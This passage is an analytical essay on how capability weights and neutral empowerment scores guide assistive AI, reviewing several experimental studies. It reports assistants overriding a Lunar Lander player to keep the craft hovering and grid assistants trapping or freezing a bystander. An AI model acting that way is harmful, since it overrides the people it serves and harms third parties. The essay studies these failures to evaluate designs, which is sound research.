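The index counts people as poor if the weights of their household's deprivations add up to at least one third. A household that lacks all six basics of living standards scores $6/18$, so its members count as poor. A household in which a child has died, and which has no electricity and poor sanitation, scores $1/6 + 2/18 = 5/18$, just below the threshold. A child's death has the same weight as cooking with wood, having no electricity and having poor sanitation combined. The economist Martin Ravallion objected to this kind of trade-off in the index. Any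 weights would have involved a trade-off that the designers had to defend, and Ravallion could find this one because they had published the weights.

Equal weights for the three areas require no survey and are easy to explain, but the people in the index's poor households did not choose them. Sabina Alkire and Maria Emma Santos, who worked on the index, tested how much the results depended on the weights by giving each area in turn half the weight and the other two a quarter each. The large majority of pairs of countries kept their order. This supports using the index to compare countries, but it is weaker evidence about an individual household near the poverty line, whose status can change with a small shift in the weights.

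In a study published in 2015, Terry Flynn and colleagues surveyed 413 people in Britain to value the levels of ICECAP-A. Each respondent saw descriptions of lives that gave one level for each of the five capabilities, such as having a little love and support but being completely independent. They picked the best and worst feature of each life, and the researchers used these choices to work out how much each level was worth. Respondents put more value on the difference between the lowest levels of a capability than between the highest. At $\zeta = 2$, individual power works the other way and favours goals that are already easy to attain. The two scales differ, because ICECAP levels describe how much of something a person can have, while Heitzig and Potham's capabilities are discounted probabilities. Still, a designer who wants a score that matches public judgments has reason to doubt the reliability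 axiom.

A survey gives more people a say than a committee does, but the result is an average. Flynn and colleagues found signs of two groups with different preferences, and adjusted for the difference to produce one set of values. An assessment would apply those average values even to a woman who cares far more about independence than about company. The five capabilities are also very broad, so someone would still have to judge how much a bus to the clinic contributes to stability or autonomy.

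### What people want and what they no longer hope for

The weights could also come from each person's own preferences. A robot could ask Ben, or infer his priorities from what he does. Some economists would weight each functioning by how strongly it correlates with people's life satisfaction. These methods account for differences between people, unlike an average, and need no theory of the good life.

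People adjust their hopes to their circumstances. Sen often cited a survey from 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, in Singur, near Calcutta. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen did not believe the widows were healthier, since widows in rural Bengal were a notably deprived group. They had learned to expect little and so complained less, and weights based on the survey answers would have directed help to the men.

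Behaviour can mislead in the same way. Ben's weights of 3 for the doctor and 0.5 for a third shop depended partly on how often he wanted each, and after years without a bus he may have stopped trying to see a doctor. Once the robot sees him try less than a sixth as often as before, the doctor's weight falls below 0.5 and the robot starts to favour the shop. It then has no reason to improve the route to the clinic, so Ben still doesn't try to go, and his behaviour continues to support the low weight.

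Preferences that people form by adapting to their circumstances can still be genuine. Someone who moves to the country may come to prefer a quiet life, and a robot that treated every modest wish as a sign of damage would be hard to live with. Sen judges a value by whether it survives reasoning and scrutiny, including discussion with others. That is a sensible standard for people talking to one another, but a robot cannot apply it just by watching them.

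Heitzig and Potham would use language models to supply the list of possible goals. A designer could use the models' statistics as weights too, which would take little extra work, since the models already exist. But weights drawn from text would favour whatever people write about most and leave out most of what the Singur widows would have wanted, since people who have given up on something seldom write about it. The models may also represent some groups badly. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with American opinion surveys and found that the models poorly reflected the views of people over 65 and of the widowed. Those models are now old, but a designer would have to repeat the comparison before using a newer one as a source of weights.

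### The charge of paternalism

If Sen's "reason to value" can overrule what a person says she wants, someone has to judge her reasons. In a 1993 review of Sen's *Inequality Reexamined*, the economist Robert Sugden asked how far anyone could use the framework in practice, given the many functionings Sen considers relevant and the disagreement among reasonable people about the good life. In 2006 he also objected on political grounds that valuing what people have reason to desire could allow others to restrict opportunities that people actually desire. He preferred to value people's opportunity to get whatever they might come to want.

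The objection is more serious for an AI system, because its developer could apply one set of weights to millions of people and keep applying it after they had changed their minds. The meaning of a capability also changes. Ratti and Graves point out that social media have altered how people understand personal relationships, and therefore what it means to expand the capability for affiliation. Weights fixed before then would have been based on an older understanding of affiliation.

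One reply to Sugden is that he has misread the phrase "reason to value". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko distinguished three interpretations of it in 2019. A woman may have reason to value something because she has herself reasoned that it is valuable, because she would value it after proper reflection or public discussion, or because it is valuable whether or not she agrees. Sugden's objection is strong against the third interpretation and weak against the first. The second is hard to apply when the reflection has not yet happened. A robot that predicts what Ben would conclude if he thought carefully may be right, but Ben cannot check the prediction, and the robot's maker may prefer one answer.

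The other reply is that a neutral score also has weights, because the way a designer divides outcomes gives some of them more influence, as in the example of the ten café dishes and one doctor. Sugden's own position involves a similar choice, since the criterion he suggested with Peter Jones depends on who counts as reasonable.

This second reply is correct, but it shows only that leaving out the weights does not remove them, and defenders of weights also need to show that someone has the right to set them. A supporter of neutrality can answer that weights which arise by accident from a world model at least express no official view of the good life. This is less reassuring than it would be if the weights were random, because they depend on what the modellers found worth describing. Explicit weights are also easier to contest. Ben can object to a table that gives a clinic 3 and a shop 1, but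 he is unlikely to notice that the robot's model describes restaurants in finer detail than hospitals. Sugden's objection comes down to how the people who live with a set of weights can change it, and neither side has answered that.

### Ranking only where the weights agree

People who cannot agree on an exact weight may still agree on a range. Sen's *intersection approach* ranks two situations only if every acceptable set of weights puts them in the same order. Suppose the people of a town agree only that mobility's weight $w$ should be between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest going to learning. Three plans for the town lead to the following scores out of 10.

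| Plan | Mobility | Learning | Total | At $w = 0.3$ | At $w = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | $4 + 2w$ | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| B | 5 | 7 | $7 - 2w$ | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| C | 4 | 5 | $5 - w$ | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The totals are linear in $w$, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. B comes first at both, so a robot can choose B without anyone settling the weight. A and C change places at $w = 1/3$, so they stay unranked. The same check works for the weighted goals in individual power, because the order of two states depends on a weighted sum. In Ben's case, clearing the path to the clinic beats clearing the path to two more shops whenever the clinic's weight is more than twice a shop's. If everyone in town puts the clinic's weight somewhere between 3 and 50 times a shop's, they would all agree on which path to clear.

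If B were unavailable, the robot could not choose between A and C on these grounds. It could leave things as they are, or ask the townspeople whether mobility deserves less than a third of the weight, which is all they would need to decide. Treating unranked plans as equally good would be a mistake. Suppose a fourth plan, D, scores 5.5 for mobility and 3.5 for learning. D is unranked against C, because its total of $3.5 + 2w$ is lower than C's when $w = 0.3$ and higher when $w = 0.7$. A robot that moved freely between unranked plans could go from A to C and then from C to D, which is worse than A on both counts. To avoid this, it has to compare each new plan with every plan it has given up, as well as with the present one.

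If the range of weights is too narrow, the robot will treat some rankings as settled when they are still in doubt. In a town that gave mobility a weight of 0.8, A would score 5.6 and B 5.4, and the robot would have chosen the wrong plan without asking. People would then keep asking to exchange B for A. A designer can check for this risk before anyone complains by widening the range until a ranking fails. The ranking of B above A fails at 0.75, just outside the range, while B beats C at any weight because it is better on both counts. If the range is too wide, the robot will refer most decisions back to people, which they will soon notice. When any weight from 0 to 1 is allowed, only Sen's dominance ordering remains.

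The method also depends on how the scores are scaled. If an examiner doubled all the marks for learning, a weight of 0.3 on mobility would no longer mean the same thing, so the townspeople have to agree on the scales before they can agree on a range of weights.

### Securing thresholds first

A designer who distrusts any weights can set a minimum for each basic capability, make the robot secure all the minimums, and use a neutral score for everything beyond them. This follows Nussbaum, whose theory specifies thresholds and leaves open what justice requires once people have reached them. The designer needs only a list of capabilities and a minimum for each, which is less than a full set of weights, though Ratti and Graves note that Nussbaum does not make clear where her own thresholds are.

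For Ben, suppose the lines are a goal-attainment capability of 0.7 for seeing a doctor and 0.7 for visiting his sister. He now has 0.648 and 0, because the minibus does not go to his sister's house. If the robot can offer a lift to both places, each capability rises to 0.9 and the robot can turn to the shops. If it has time for only one offer a day, it cannot meet both lines and needs weights again. Adding up the shortfalls favours the lift to his sister, which leaves a total shortfall of 0.052, while the lift to the clinic leaves 0.7. But a plain sum treats a shortfall of 0.1 in access to medical care the same as a shortfall of 0.1 in access to family. Nussbaum would say that either choice wrongs Ben, since each capability is an entitlement. That is a good reason to find the robot more time, but it does not settle which lift to offer when there is time for only one.

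Two complications arise even when there is enough of everything. First, one person's capability can depend on another person not using theirs. Each parent of small children may be able to take a demanding job only if the other does not. A robot that checked the parents one at a time would find both above the threshold, so it has to check whether both could be above it at once. Second, some people cannot choose. Capability theorists generally accept that for infants, or for people with advanced dementia, the aim should be that they actually eat well and stay healthy. For an older woman whose memory is failing, a threshold on the ability to cook may have to become a threshold on being fed, and somebody has to decide when.

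A threshold acts like an enormous weight below the line and an ordinary one above it, so errors in its position matter most for people close to it. If the line for seeing a doctor were 0.6, Ben would already be above it and the robot would go straight to the shops. A designer could detect this error by finding people who pass every minimum and still go without care. If the line were 0.95, even a lift in one step would not reach it, and the robot would spend all its time on an impossible target. The robot's records would show that it never got to the neutral stage. A missing item is harder to detect. If the list left out privacy, an alarm that reported the older woman's movements to her son would not break any minimum, and only her complaint would reveal the omission.

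### Starting neutral and learning a person's goals

The middle ground that Heitzig and Potham suggest, between their neutral score and assistance games, leaves open how fast the robot should learn a person's goals and forget them. In a simple version, the robot updates its probability $p_g$ for each goal by Bayes' rule, multiplying it by how likely the person's latest action would be if she had that goal and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. It then forgets a little:

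$$p_g \;\to\; (1 - \lambda)\,p_g + \frac{\lambda}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of goals and $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting. At $\lambda = 1$ the robot returns to equal probabilities after every step and only empowers. At $\lambda = 0$ it never forgets, and becomes an assistant.

When Ben walks to the corner shop, the robot starts with a probability of one third each for bread, a chat and the bus to the clinic, and the walk does not change these probabilities. Then he boards the bus. If he would do so nine times in ten when he wanted the clinic, and one time in twenty when he wanted bread or a chat, the probability of the clinic rises to 0.9. With no further evidence and $\lambda = 0.1$ a day, forgetting lowers it to 0.60 after a week. Forgetting also keeps the probability of every goal at $\lambda/N$ or above, here about 0.03, so the robot never rules out any goal.

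This method needs no public agreement, and the weights belong to the person they affect. But unlike the neutral version, it requires Ben's robot to watch him, and the designer still has to find out separately how much each goal matters to him.

Some wrong beliefs show up quickly. If Ben took the bus only to return a neighbour's umbrella, the robot will have given a low probability to what he does when he next goes out for bread. A designer can measure this surprise in bits as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the robot gave to the action. A probability of 90 per cent gives 0.15 bits, and one of 5 per cent gives 4.3. If the average surprise stays higher than the robot's own probabilities imply, its beliefs are wrong.

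Other errors produce no surprise. If the robot concludes that Ben does not want a doctor and stops supporting the bus, he stays at home as predicted, which confirms the belief for as long as the bus is gone. People's goals may also drift towards whatever the robot makes easy, which improves its predictions. To detect this drift, a designer could check whether users' goals are narrowing compared with those of similar people who have no robot. To test its belief about Ben, the robot would have to ask him, or restore the bus from time to time and see whether he uses it. Even that may fail with someone who gave up on doctors long ago. A threshold for medical care would keep the bus running whatever the robot believed about his wishes.

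## Testing assistants trained to enlarge people's options

A neutral score seems to avoid the mistake in which Ben's robot stops supporting the bus and then treats his staying at home as proof that he never wanted it. An assistant trained on such a score forms no belief about Ben's goals, so it can't misjudge them. Several teams have built assistants this way and compared them with assistants that infer goals. Exact empowerment takes too much computation in all but the smallest worlds, so each team used a substitute that is easier to compute, and these substitutes introduce their own weights.

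### Rewarding the spread of end states

*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its idea with a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but a robot that wrongly infers she wants B opens only B. A robot that raises her empowerment instead opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because it is too small for her, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

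The first test used a grid where a simulated person walks straight towards a goal but heavy blocks hem her in. The robot can move the blocks and sees everything except the goal. It estimated her empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. The rival method kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after every step. Each method had 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and a trial failed if she had not arrived after 1,000 steps. The table gives the share of successful trials, with the average number of steps in brackets.

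| Method | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance, a cheaper substitute | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
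| Robot that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference worked best when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. When it wasn't, the robot sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, and both stayed stuck until time ran out. Empowerment never failed, but the person took longer to arrive. The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes goal inference look somewhat better than it was. Du and colleagues point out that the robot could have broken the deadlock by switching to empowerment, since moving the block away would have given the person somewhere to go.

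Variance became necessary once real people were involved, because the assistant had to learn while they played. The program starts from the present state, simulates several runs of random actions, and measures how widely the end states are spread:

$$\text{AvE}(s) = \operatorname{Var}(S_T \mid s).$$

Du and colleagues' substitute for empowerment, the variance of the places a person might end up, is quick to compute but measures something different. Suppose Ben can reach either two places 10 kilometres apart or five shops spaced a kilometre apart along one street. With positions in kilometres, the variance is 25 for the two places and 2 for the five shops, whereas empowerment is 1 bit for the two places and 2.32 bits for the shops. The substitute therefore gives more weight to options that are farther apart. It also counts variety Ben doesn't control, because a bus that goes to either of the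 two places at random produces the same variance as a taxi that goes where he asks. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the noise is small and the same everywhere.

The test with people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A program, the copilot, shared the controls. It could not see the landing site, but it remembered the player's last 20 inputs and could replace an input that looked much worse than the best alternative. During training it received

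$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}},$$

where $R_{\text{original}}$ rewarded successful landings and the variance stood in for $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$. Twenty people played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained at $c = 0$, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17 per cent without it, a difference far too large to put down to chance.

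This study is the best evidence from people that the idea can help, but it doesn't support a purely neutral objective, because the copilot also had a reward for landing and the most successful setting for $c$ was only 0.001. When $c$ was too high, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft in the air, where the spread of future positions is greatest. A commenter cited this hovering lander against Jacob Cannell's argument. In terms of value-weighted empowerment, the copilot worked best with a strong term for worth and a weak one for choice.

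The players' reports were mixed. They agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot had made parts of the task easier, 6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale. They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control, 4.7 against 3.6, but that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for asking seven questions. Players commented that the copilot made the craft steadier but gave them less control over the sideways thrusters. They got what they wanted more often, but perhaps had less of what G. A. Cohen would call freedom.

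### Learning from what people actually do

Random runs are a poor guide to what a purposeful person can reach. On an empty grid, a random walk of ten steps ends ten cells due east about once in a million tries, but someone who wants to get there can walk straight to it. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the random runs with the person's own behaviour. Their target is *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the actions the person actually takes and the states that follow, summed over time with a discount. This measure drops the maximum over all possible ways of acting, and corresponds roughly to realised influence in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' chain.

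To estimate it, they used *contrastive learning*, which trains a neural network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The program records many moments and, for each, a state that occurred some time later. One network encodes the present state together with the actions of both the person and the robot. Another encodes the state and the robot's action alone, and a third encodes the later state. Training raises the score of each moment paired with its own future and lowers the score of moments paired with the futures of others. Subtracting the second network's match from the first's then gives, up to a constant,

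$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)},$$

where $a^H$ is the person's action and $s^+$ the later state. This is how much more likely her action made the future that came about, and the robot learns by trial and error to make it large.

The robot has to observe what Ben does, but it doesn't need a list of goals, a model of how the world works or a theory of why he does it.

The method also has a theoretical guarantee. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be effective empowerment, $\mathcal{J}$ the reward the person collects on average over the objectives she might have, and $\beta$ how reliably she acts on her objective. If the horizon is long enough and she could reach every state, then

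$$\mathcal{J} \;\geq\; \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

The proof assumes that her possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states of the world, which is Arrow's assumption of complete ignorance again. A reward for a particular setting of some useless switches is then as likely as a reward for reaching a clinic. This is why the theorem is consistent with the example of the switchboard and the locked doors.

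Myers and colleagues tested the method on Du's grid with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, it matched the variance method after a slower start. With more, it earned significantly higher rewards, while the variance method did worse than a robot that moved at random. They then tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, using a program that imitated human play in place of a person. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

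| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Reward inference | Variance | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The contrastive method did best in every kitchen. But the method that inferred the cook's reward did about as well as a random helper in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so we can't use these results to compare empowerment with goal inference that works. In one recorded game, the trained helper waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Adding to the same pot made the cook's action matter more, whereas finishing the other pot would not have.

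Unlike empowerment and capabilities, effective empowerment depends on what a person does. If Ben has a perfect taxi but always asks to go home, his effective empowerment is zero because his requests never vary. If years without a bus have taught him not to try to reach the clinic, none of his actions lead there, and a robot that learns from his behaviour has little to gain by clearing the path. The bus trap then returns through the training data, even though the robot has no explicit belief about his goals.

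The team describes another failure that a better estimate would not fix. Having a child leaves a family with far fewer options for where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders them from having one. The measure gives the assistant a reason to do so, because it counts the lost holiday options and has no term for the child's worth. The team also observes that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an agent that minimises someone's empowerment, which could be used to handicap political opponents.

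### Stopping where the text becomes unpredictable

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from games to a tool people use at work, an assistant that suggests the next piece of a program. Programmers complain that such assistants start well and then write long stretches of wrong code that people have to fix. The researchers wanted an assistant that stops where the programmer has a real decision to make.

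Let $t$ be the program so far, $X$ the next piece the programmer would write and $F$ the text that eventually follows. Her effective empowerment at that point is at most the uncertainty about what she will write:

$$I(X;F \mid t) \;\leq\; H(X \mid t).$$

If a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them gives her almost no influence, so the assistant may as well write them for her. The method uses a language model to estimate the probability $p$ of a continuation. For each place in a finished program, it takes the longest continuation whose total surprise, $-\log_2 p$, stays below a threshold $\eta$, and trains the assistant to produce exactly that continuation. Suppose the programmer has just begun a loop. The model gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.98 to the next three pieces of text, which finish the loop's first line, and 0.3 to the fourth, which starts the loop's body.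 The total surprise is 0.26 bits after three pieces and 1.99 after four, so at $\eta = 0.32$ the assistant stops after the third and leaves the body to her.

The training needs only finished text, with no ratings, no record of accepted suggestions and no guess about what the program is for. In the experiments, though, a language model had written the programs too. Ellis and colleagues used one attempted solution to each of 4,138 competition problems, whether or not it worked.

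Entropy measures how hard a choice is to predict, not how much depends on it. A programmer's choice of variable name may be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant would stop and leave it to her, much as useless switches raise a person's empowerment score. The opposite error could do more damage. If most programs of some kind leave out a safety check, leaving it out is predictable, and the assistant fills in the code without it. Entropy gives only an upper bound on influence over the text, so low entropy guarantees low influence, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictable text is right.

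In the simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer. It accepted or rejected each suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) of its own. The table shows the share of 554 competition problems it solved.

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Trained on the entropy rule | Best other assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma 3, 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
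| Qwen3, 8B | Gemma 3, 27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3, 14B | Gemma 3, 27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.3, 70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | Llama 3.3, 70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3, 14B | Llama 3.3, 70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The rule came out ahead in all six pairings, though the two-point gap in the fifth is within the margin of error. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192 per cent over an assistant trained on continuations of fixed length, but the detailed results do not support that average. Against the assistant trained on 20 tokens at a time, the gains range from 31 to 191 per cent and average about 107. None of the comparisons includes the simulated programmer working alone, so some of the advantage may come from the assistant interfering less.

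Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two small Python problems for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant followed the entropy rule with $\eta = 4$, which allows continuations with a total probability as low as 1 in 16. The simulations had required about 80 per cent. The other assistant was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

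Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the entropy-rule assistant. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. It made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the comparison assistant, and each was roughly half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions against 6.2, and later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion against 12.9. This supports the claim that programmers like an assistant that ends its suggestions at a suitable point. The study reports no success rates for the human participants, so we can't tell whether they finished more of the problem.

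The simulations are a reason not to use acceptance of suggestions as a proxy for success. With Llama models as both the assistant and the programmer, an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens had 54 per cent of its suggestions accepted, and the programmer solved 16 per cent of the problems. With the entropy rule, 32 per cent of suggestions were accepted, and the programmer solved 28 per cent of the problems. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval than average to potentially distorting conversations.

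### One person's gain and another's loss

All these assistants helped one person with no one else around. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander. In its small grid worlds, a user and a bystander each walk to a goal for a reward. The task doesn't make them compete, since both can stand on the same goal square. Boxes trap the user in a corner at the start, and an assistant learns to raise the user's score without knowing either person's goal. The team trained assistants on four neutral scores: the mutual information between actions and end positions under random behaviour, the variance of end states, the number of distinct end states, and their entropy.

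In one grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into the only hallway, which shut the bystander in. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards but never did, because nothing in its score depended on the bystander. In a second grid, where it could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. In another grid, the assistant had no body and could move any box or freeze the bystander for four steps. It froze the bystander more and more often as training went on. The bystander was worse off under all four scores in every grid.

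The researchers designed these grids by hand to contain a bottleneck. When they moved the goals and keys in the first grid to make 110 variations, the assistant trained on empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The four exceptions had a goal in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. For a revised version of the paper, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues generated random layouts on five-by-five grids. Assistants trained on empowerment lowered the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 per cent of them, depending on the condition, so the harm is not limited to a few contrived layouts. These rates don't estimate how common the harm would be in homes or hospitals, because the generator always boxes the user in and leaves the bystander a clear path at first, which gives the bystander more to lose.

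Assistants that worked from the user's inferred goal disempowered the bystander in 49 to 96 per cent of cases, a worse result than that of assistants trained to enlarge the user's options. A designer who favours weights might expect the opposite, since an assistant that knows the user's goal has no reason to open up floor she doesn't need. One plausible reason for the result is that its objective covers only the route to one square, so boxes may end up anywhere else. Weighting the user's options by their worth does not protect a bystander whose options are given no weight.

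The obvious repair is to train the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the first assistant had done harm, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The bystander's reward rose and the user's fell, both significantly. In one layout that the team examined closely, both people still did better than with an assistant that moved at random. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the bystander's gain justifies the user's loss, and note that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each can do.

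A plain sum is only one way to combine different people's empowerment. Suppose the assistant can free the user and leave the hallway open, which gives her 1.8 bits and the bystander 3, or block the hallway, which gives each of them 2. An assistant that counts only the user blocks the hallway because she gains 0.2 bits. The sum is 4.8 bits with the hallway open and 4 with it blocked. Heitzig and Potham's group formula, with $\xi = 1$, gives 1.28 for the open hallway and 1 for the blocked one. The bystander experiments did not include that formula.

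### Signs that a neutral score is failing

Most of these tests measured whether someone reached a goal, landed a craft or passed a set of checks. In the human coding study, people also said which assistant they liked. Yang and colleagues measured empowerment itself for two people. None of the teams asked whether the options an assistant had opened were worth having. The question could not arise in the grids, because Du and colleagues placed the goals at random, so no cell was worth more than another except by luck. A neutral score is right for such a world, but success there is little evidence that it would work in a town with one clinic and many shops, where some options are worth more than others.

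In a real deployment, the clearest warning sign is an empowerment score that rises while people achieve less of what they want. This happened with Du's copilot. As the weight on empowerment increased, the spread of future positions grew and the landings stopped. An operator can check for the same pattern by recording people's goals before a session, then comparing the score the assistant is pursuing with either their success or the lower bound that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive from logs.

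In ordinary life, the counterpart of hovering is failing to commit. Signing a lease, finishing a degree and having a child all close off options. If people with the assistant do these things later or less often than similar people without it, and say they had meant to do them, then training on the score has preserved their options at the expense of using them. A drop in commitments alone doesn't prove this, since an assistant may also talk someone out of a bad lease. Evaluators therefore have to ask the people concerned, preferably some time afterwards.

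A designer can run a cheaper check without users by training or running the same assistant on two accurate descriptions of the world, one of which divides some outcomes more finely, and seeing whether its choices change. Du and colleagues' grid program counted the final positions of both the blocks and the person, while Yang and colleagues' estimate recorded only people's positions. If a difference like that changes which path the assistant clears for Ben, the score is not neutral in practice.

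The most direct test is to show Ben's neighbours the two results the assistant could bring about, three places including a clinic or four places without one, and ask which they would rather have. If they regularly pick the result with the lower score, counting options has failed by their own standards. The sample has to be larger than in the coding study, where 14 preferences out of 18 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52 to 94 per cent. It also has to include people who have stopped expecting to see a doctor.

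When harm does appear, the designer still has to find out whether the assistant's neutrality about the worth of options caused it. Du and colleagues included a robot that knew the goal, and the same control is useful here. If an assistant that accurately knows what the user wants does the same damage, weighting her options will not fix it, and the cause is probably that the score leaves some people out, as with the blocked hallway. If the damage disappears, the harm came from ignoring the worth of her options.

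None of the four studies trained one assistant on a neutral score and another on the same score weighted by worth, then asked people which assistant left them better off. Du and colleagues came closest by varying $c$ between 0.00001 and 10 in their simulations, which changes the balance between a task and the freedom to do anything else. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who follow up Heitzig and Potham's measure, compare the scores of single states, but they note that a deployed system would add up its score over all the states it visits, which can change how a policy scores. A fair trial would therefore have to train both assistants with the same approximation, let them run, and judge them by rankings people gave before they knew which assistant they would get.
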